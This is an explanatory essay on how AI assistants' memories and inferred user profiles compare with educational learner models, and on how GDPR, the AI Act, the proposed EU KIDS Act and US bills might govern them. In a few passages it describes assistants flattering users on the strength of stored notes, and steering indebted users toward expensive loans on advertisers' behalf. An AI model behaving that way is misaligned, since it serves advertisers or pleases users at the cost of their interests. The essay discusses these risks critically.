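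Participants cared a lot about who would use the inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 for OpenAI using them to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. This fits Nissenbaum's theory that the same information can be acceptable with one recipient and wrong with another. The 18 participants were confident with AI and had agreed to let a tool analyse their chats, so people in general may be less comfortable.

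### Compared with a learner model

| | Learner model | Assistant's user model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Usually skills in one subject | Anything the user mentions, including other people |
| Explicitness | Often a number for each named skill | Notes in ordinary language, plus inferences that nobody writes down |
| Duration | Can end with the course or school year | Can last for years, unless the user deletes it |
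| Who benefits | The student, her school and the software company | The user, the AI company and sometimes advertisers |
| Who can inspect it | Teachers, and the student if the school shows her | The user, in part |

The contrast between tutoring systems and assistants is weaker in some cases. A neural learner model is no easier to interpret than an assistant's internal workings, and the text profiles in a tutor like DeepTutor look much like an assistant's saved memories. An assistant's notes can be easier for a student to see than a school's skill estimates, because the company puts the notes in her settings, while the school may never show her the dashboard.

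The larger difference is that a student's next few answers correct a learner model that overrates her, while conversation rarely tests an assistant's notes. If the notes describe her as a confident mathematician and the assistant's answers become more flattering as a result, she may well be pleased and have no reason to object. Her reaction then leaves the note uncorrected and may even seem to confirm it.

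People other than the student can also check a learner model. A teacher who sees an estimate of 0.95 beside a page of mistakes can overrule it, and an inspector or parent can ask the school how it uses the figure. When the student uses an assistant on her own account at home, usually nobody else can notice that its model of her is wrong. If she has linked her ChatGPT account to a parent's, the parent can manage some of the memory settings.

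## Whether the rules for learners can govern assistants

No single law defines when adaptation in education becomes restricted. But beyond the GDPR's ordinary duties, a learner model is mostly unrestricted if it meets four conditions. It must serve the student's learning. It must not be used in decisions that shape her education or career, such as a grade or a school place. It must avoid certain kinds of evidence, above all her face or voice as a sign of her mood. It must also stay within extra limits where an institution has power over her, which is why a school can't require an emotion-reading language app that she is allowed to use at home.

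An assistant on her own phone meets few of the rules behind these conditions.

| Condition | Main rules in education | What is left when she uses an assistant at home |
|---|---|---|
| Serves learning | School privacy laws, GDPR limits on reuse | The GDPR, with purposes that the company words itself |
| Feeds no consequential decision | AI Act Annex III, GDPR Article 22 | Both, but often nobody is deciding anything |
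| Avoids certain evidence | AI Act Article 5(1)(f), GDPR Article 9 | Article 9, and high-risk duties for reading emotion from a face or voice |
| Extra limits under institutional power | Article 5(1)(f), doubts about consent | Very little |

### Purpose and decisions

Anyone can check whether an item belongs in a mathematics program's records by asking whether it helps to choose the next exercise. That test doesn't work for an assistant. Knowing that a user has a small child could improve answers about recipes, holidays, tax or sleep, so a company can justify keeping almost any detail on the grounds that it might help. The GDPR requires specific purposes, and the UK's code for children rejects vague ones, but a company could comply on paper by listing forty specific purposes and still keep most of the data.

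The condition about decisions applies most readily to assistants, because it doesn't depend on where an inference came from. If an employer rejected an applicant because of something an assistant had inferred about her, the AI Act's recruitment rules and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions could both apply. The *SCHUFA* ruling would probably also cover an assistant company that sold reliability scores to lenders, if the lenders drew strongly on them.

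Most of an assistant's influence, however, doesn't come through decisions. Suppose the student asks which college courses might suit her, and the assistant leaves out engineering because it has noted that she struggles with mathematics. Nobody has refused her anything, and the European Commission keeps websites that suggest degree courses off the high-risk list for much the same reason. That reasoning is sensible for a site she visits once, but less convincing for an assistant she consults about nearly everything for five years.

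The GDPR partly addresses this. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that advertising can sometimes affect people seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. Its example was someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans. An assistant whose answers steered that person toward such loans might also fall under Article 22, but the person would have trouble proving it, because they never see the answers the assistant would have given somebody else.

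### Evidence and power

The ban on inferring emotions covers biometric data in workplaces and education. An assistant at home that infers sadness from typed words falls outside it because of both the setting and the type of data. Extending the ban to homes would be a mistake. Someone who writes that her father has died expects the reply to take account of her grief, and software that couldn't do so would be worse for her.

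Article 9 of the GDPR carries over to assistants better because it depends on what an inference reveals. A note that a user is probably depressed is health data whether it comes from a webcam, an essay or a month of chats, and whether or not it is true. But the rule is hard to enforce because a company may never write the inference down.

A user can stop using an assistant at any time, but switching to another becomes harder as the record of her grows. The GDPR lets people take their data to another service, and the Working Party read this as covering what they provided, including records of their activity, but not what the company inferred from it. A user who switches can therefore bring her old chats but has no right to bring the inferences that made the assistant useful. This meets the power condition much more weakly than a school's hold over a pupil does, and it justifies a right to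 leave more than it justifies a ban.

### General-purpose systems under the AI Act

A general-purpose assistant has no risk tier of its own. Under the general principles in the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines, its classification depends, as for any other product, on what its provider presents it for, in the marketing as well as the terms and conditions.

An assistant for writing, coding and general questions is not high-risk merely because a teacher could ask it to grade essays, but it probably is if the company's page for schools shows a teacher using it that way. If everything an assistant can do counted, every assistant would be high-risk under most headings of Annex III, and the category would no longer distinguish one assistant from another.

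The drawback of this approach is that it ignores the user model. An assistant could store ten years of someone's health worries, quarrels and debts without becoming more likely to be classed as high-risk, because profiling affects classification only once a system has a listed use. The education rules have the same drawback, but it does less harm there because a mathematics program rarely collects information about debts.

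### When a school grades with an assistant

Under Article 25, a school becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system, explicitly including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. Suppose a university gives an assistant its marking scheme and fifty graded essays, names the result Essay Marker and tells lecturers to use it for coursework. Once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, the university would need a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

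It would be documenting a model that it didn't build and can't stop the company from changing. If it tested Essay Marker on 200 old essays in September and the company replaced the underlying model in January, the results would be for a system that lecturers no longer used. If the company had clearly ruled out high-risk use, it could also refuse to help with the documents.

Standard usage policies may not clearly rule out high-risk uses. OpenAI's October 2025 policies barred people from automating high-stakes decisions in education without human review. But the Commission holds that grading software is high-risk even when a teacher reviews the grades, so a policy that forbids only unreviewed grading seems to allow a high-risk use. A university could argue that OpenAI must therefore help it comply, and OpenAI could answer that it never offered the assistant for grading. The Commission's planned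 guidelines on Article 25 should settle this.

If the university instead buys a grading product that another company has built on the same model, that company is the provider and the university is only a deployer, with much lighter duties. Article 25 thus gives universities a good reason to buy rather than build, which may be safer for students but will benefit the larger suppliers.

It is less clear whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply when a teacher pastes 28 essays into her personal account, since one person's habit may not change a system's intended purpose. The data protection problem is clearer, because she has sent pupils' work, perhaps with their names on it, to a company that may have no contract with the school. If she asks only for comments that pupils can use or ignore, the high-risk rules don't apply, but the data protection problem is the same.

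### Rules that could carry over

The education rules cannot govern assistants unchanged, but some of the ideas behind them could if they applied to each record instead of to the whole product.

One option is to keep separate memories for separate purposes. What the student says about fractions would go into a schoolwork memory that the assistant opens only for schoolwork, while her questions about feeling sick would stay in another memory or in none. This would make the purpose test easier to apply, because somebody could check whether the memory was used for schoolwork. It also follows Nissenbaum's idea that information should stay within the setting it came from. OpenAI and Anthropic moved some way towards this in 2025, when they let users keep a project's memory apart from the rest.

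Separate memories are hard to maintain because people mix subjects when they talk. The student's request for help with fractions before her Saturday shift belongs in two memories. Either she does the sorting, which few people will keep up, or software does it, and software that decides whether a message is about health has already made an inference about health. Imperfect sorting would still be better than one shared memory, provided that doubtful items stay out of every memory.

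Open learner models also suggest that users should be able to see and correct what an assistant holds about them, and the main assistants already allow this for saved notes. Like the Portuguese tutoring system Mr Collins, an assistant could also show its evidence, by linking each note to the message it came from. The user who had pasted in someone else's job advertisement would then see why the system had got them wrong. But a list of notes can't show inferences that exist only inside the model, so this safeguard covers what a company stores but not everything that shapes an answer.

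The last and probably most valuable idea is to keep inferences away from advertisers, employers and insurers. The rule would have to forbid using inferences on their behalf as well as passing them on, because a company can use an inference for an advertiser without disclosing it. OpenAI, for example, gives advertisers only totals, but it picks which advertisement to show. If a firm pays to reach people who have trouble sleeping, it can also guess that anyone who clicks is one of them.

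European law doesn't clearly ban profiling-based advertising to minors in AI assistants. The Digital Services Act's ban covers online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, and a private chat doesn't obviously fit that description. In the United States, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have proposed a more direct rule in the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill on AI systems and children that would prohibit advertising targeted at children and the sale or sharing of their personal information.

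### Four hard examples

Suppose a user says that she is new to fractions, and the assistant explains them in simpler words. This easy case satisfies all four conditions if "what she asked for" replaces "learning". It goes wrong only if the assistant applies its note about her to unrelated subjects. An assistant that remembers her as a beginner might simplify an explanation of her tenancy agreement and leave out the clause on repairs. Keeping the note in a memory used only for schoolwork would prevent that. The mistake would be harder to prevent if the assistant had never saved a note and was guessing her level of education from her spelling, since it could misjudge a surgeon writing in her third language. The assistant could deal with both problems by asking whether she wants the short version.

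A user who mentions that she has ADHD and asks for short, numbered steps has disclosed health data to get help that suits her. The Commission leaves the parallel case in education, the companion for students with dyslexia or ADHD, outside the high-risk class. The company still needs a ground under Article 9, usually her explicit consent, and sending a chat message isn't clearly consent to a permanent record. The assistant could often avoid the problem by saving only "prefers short, numbered steps" and not the diagnosis. She would get the same help, and the diagnosis couldn't appear in a draft job application six months later. If she wants the diagnosis saved, perhaps because she often asks about medication, the assistant can ask her first.

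Inferred depression is much harder to govern. Suppose a user never mentions her mood, but over a month asks about sleeping badly, cancelling plans and cheap ways to eat. She has agreed to nothing, and a stored label of depression would be health data that she doesn't know exists. A purpose test might allow the label, since the company could say that it makes the assistant's replies kinder. Separate memories offer little protection, because each question is innocent and the inference comes from combining them.

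The best argument for making the inference is safety. If she writes that she wants to die, the assistant should respond, and a rule that made it ignore what she wrote the night before would be hard to defend. But responding to what she has said is different from inferring an illness from her shopping. A workable rule would let the assistant act on explicit signs of danger, keep the relevant messages for a short time for that purpose only, and never use them to label her. Some people whose depression shows only in patterns of behavior would get no help under this rule. That seems the smaller harm, because such guesses would often be wrong and little is known about whether acting on them helps.

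In the fourth example, a university licenses an assistant for all its students and gives staff a dashboard. If the dashboard shows that a third of a course asked about the same proof, the lecturer can teach it again, and the Commission would probably treat this as ordinary learning analytics. If it lists students by name with the words "seems anxious", the AI Act's emotion ban still doesn't apply, because the label is based on text. Yet the university has the power over students that the ban was meant to address.

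The GDPR would provide most of the relevant rules. The university would usually be the controller, it would need a legal basis for the health inference, and it would have to tell students what staff could see. If staff used the dashboard to assign marks or detect cheating in exams, the high-risk rules would apply too. None of these rules address the students' likely mistake, which is to treat the licensed assistant like the one on their phones and confide in it out of habit. The safest design would show staff only counts for groups large enough to hide individuals, show students exactly the same screen, and let a student send her own record to an adviser if she chooses.

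### Drawing the line at memory

In each of these examples, the trouble starts or gets worse when the assistant carries something from one conversation to the next. That suggests drawing the line at whether the assistant's model of the user persists, regardless of purpose or evidence. A tester can check this without establishing what the company intended, by mentioning a fact, opening a new chat and seeing whether the assistant uses it.

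The idea comes mainly from concern about AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, lists memory as one of four features that create lasting, relationship-like engagement, along with constant availability, a human-like design and mirroring the user's feelings. In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted that the EU still had no specific legal framework for companions.

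Article 14 of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots. As Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, these systems could not, by default, use information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it. The reason given in Recital 32 is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

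The word "analysis" covers what the system concluded as well as what the child said. Article 14 would therefore limit text-based mood inference, which the AI Act's ban does not cover, but only when the system tried to use the inference in a later conversation. Article 14 would also require providers to avoid designs likely to create emotional dependency and to assess risks before release.

An exception for safety is necessary but awkward. Roeingh gives the example of a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening, and calls the conflict a memory paradox. For the chatbot to recall that conversation when it matters, the company has to store and check it, but it can't know in advance which conversations will matter. The company would therefore probably still hold the whole record, and the chatbot would merely refrain from using most of it. This would make a child safer from a chatbot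 that exploits what she confides, but would not protect her from a data breach.

The rule could also affect adults. Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. On that reading, a 45-year-old might have to prove her age, or let the company estimate it, before her assistant could remember her conversations. The company would then have to infer every user's age to decide whose conversations it may remember.

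### Whether a chatbot could remember fractions

The exception Roeingh describes is for safety, and trouble with fractions isn't a safety matter. If the rule passes in that form, a general chatbot could not by default remember from one day to the next that a pupil had confused numerators and denominators. This is one of the least harmful things an assistant could remember, and the four conditions would easily allow it.

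There are ways around this. "By default" implies that somebody could switch memory on, though much depends on whether that is the pupil, her parent or her school. The pupil could also stay in one long conversation, or paste her own notes into a new one. A mathematics program that sets problems and records answers probably isn't a conversational chatbot, so its learner model could continue as before. A tutor that teaches through conversation is harder to classify. Roeingh finds the boundaries of the definitions difficult to predict, and a company might have to choose between letting its tutor converse freely and letting it keep a memory of the pupil.

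The earlier example of Bayesian knowledge tracing, in which a new student needed three right answers in a row to show mastery, gives a rough idea of the loss. A tutor that kept no record of her overnight would need those three answers again for each skill, so in a course with 12 skills it would take 36 questions to get back to where it was the day before. A good tutor could cut this to a few well-chosen questions or ask her what she did last time. The evidence that long memory improves learning is also thin, since the measured gain came from simulated students. The loss is therefore modest, and it is greatest for a child who has no other tutor.

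A general exception for education would be too wide. California's experience with "school purposes" suggests that companies would soon describe their companions as educational. A narrower exception could restore the useful part of memory by letting a chatbot keep a list of topics and skills that the pupil can see and delete, but nothing about her feelings, health, family or friends.

### Supporters, critics and status

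Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Children's organisations have mostly been favourable. The European network Eurochild called the proposal a necessary step, and Ireland's children's ombudsman welcomed its aims. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports putting companions and general chatbots under one framework, because children use both for schoolwork and company. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also recommends five changes, centred on Article 14, and wants the protections clearly defined and independently verified.

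Most criticism has concerned other parts of the proposal. In *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, LaCasse quotes BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, who said that age verification raised privacy concerns and was "not a silver bullet". CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warned that stores of age and identity data would attract criminals. These objections also apply to the memory rule, which depends on knowing who is a minor. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock says that companies whose services aren't aimed at children could face new duties.

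OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* asks for targeted, harmonised rules "without limiting access to beneficial tools". This position is general enough to leave room for both agreement and conflict. Article 14 would decide whether memory counts as a beneficial tool.

*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) raises a different objection, that the proposal relies heavily on parents. Children under 13 generally couldn't have social media accounts, but they could use chatbots if a parent enabled and controlled access. In a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents, 40 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26 percent. Among 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14 percent confided in it. Only 32 percent of parents felt well enough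 supported to guide their children. If parents could switch memory on, many would decide without knowing what the chatbot would remember.

The European Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text before the proposal becomes law, and either could rewrite Article 14. Under the Commission's version, the AI Act's supervisors would enforce the chatbot rules, data protection authorities would keep their existing role, and fines could reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. LaCasse describes the duties as applying to very large platforms. But Roeingh mentions that micro and small companies are exempt from one of them, the duty to monitor risks after release, which would be odd if the law covered only very large platforms. A small company that makes a talking tutor should therefore assume that Article 14 could apply to it.

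Two American bills take different approaches. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, the CHATBOT Act relies on parents and would make companies require a family account for any user they know is under 13. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would go further than the European proposal in one respect. According to EPIC (2026), which endorsed it in April, the bill would ban companies from profiling minors and from using their data for anything except responding to them or addressing safety.

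A reply that uses yesterday's mistake with fractions is a direct response to the pupil, so the second ban would seem to allow it, but the first might not. The findings at the start of the U.S. Congress bill state that chatbots use "profiling tactics to personalize outputs", which makes personalisation itself sound like the offence. If "profiling" in such a law meant what it means in the GDPR, an estimate of a child's skill with fractions would be illegal, however helpful it was. The GDPR itself is milder. Recital 38, which Eurochild (2026) quotes in a joint letter on the AI Act amendments, says that children merit specific protection when companies use their data to create "personality or user profiles", which calls for care but doesn't forbid the profile.

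### A duty of loyalty

All these rules restrict what a company may keep or use, but some legal scholars would instead restrict whose interests it may serve. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that companies that collect people's data in a relationship of trust should owe them duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposing that a company should not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it.

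A duty of loyalty suits assistants unusually well because it doesn't require a single purpose. A doctor may hear about a patient's marriage, job and drinking. The law forbids her to use what she hears against the patient, but doesn't require her to list a purpose for each topic. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues applied this argument to AI, proposing that designers should minimise conflicts of interest between a system's users and its makers and disclose any that remain.

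A loyalty duty gives sensible answers to most of the hard examples. An assistant is loyal when it simplifies its wording on request, or when it remembers that someone who wants shorter steps has ADHD. Using either piece of information to choose that person's advertisements is at least suspect, and selling an inference of depression to an insurer is plainly disloyal. The duty also covers flattery, which none of the four conditions addresses. An assistant that remembers and flatters someone's opinions may please that person but serve them badly. A loyal adviser sometimes has to correct people, such as a student who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5.

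Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that earns its money from advertising can't put its users first without changing its business. They also feared that a vague duty would replace firmer rules on market power and data collection. Both points apply to assistants that carry advertisements. They are weaker for assistants funded by subscriptions, though the companies that sell these also gain when people use them more than is good for them.

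The university's assistant raises another difficulty because a student uses it but the university pays for it. If she confides that she is thinking of leaving, loyalty to her requires keeping that private, but the university may have bought the system partly to find out. A useful law would have to establish that the duty is owed to the user. It would also have to avoid letting a company overrule an adult for her own good, which is the objection Rubel and Jones raised against universities.

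Legislators have made little progress. Congress hasn't passed the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 and has since reintroduced. The bill would forbid online services to use people's data to benefit themselves to users' detriment if the use would cause foreseeable physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive. The "detriment" test is modest and would probably allow much of the advertising that worries critics.

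Enforcement would at least be more practical for assistants than for most companies, because a regulator can test an assistant directly. It could ask for advice on borrowing a thousand times, half with a stored profile of someone in debt and half without, and compare how often the assistant mentions expensive loans. Jain and colleagues used much the same method to measure flattery.
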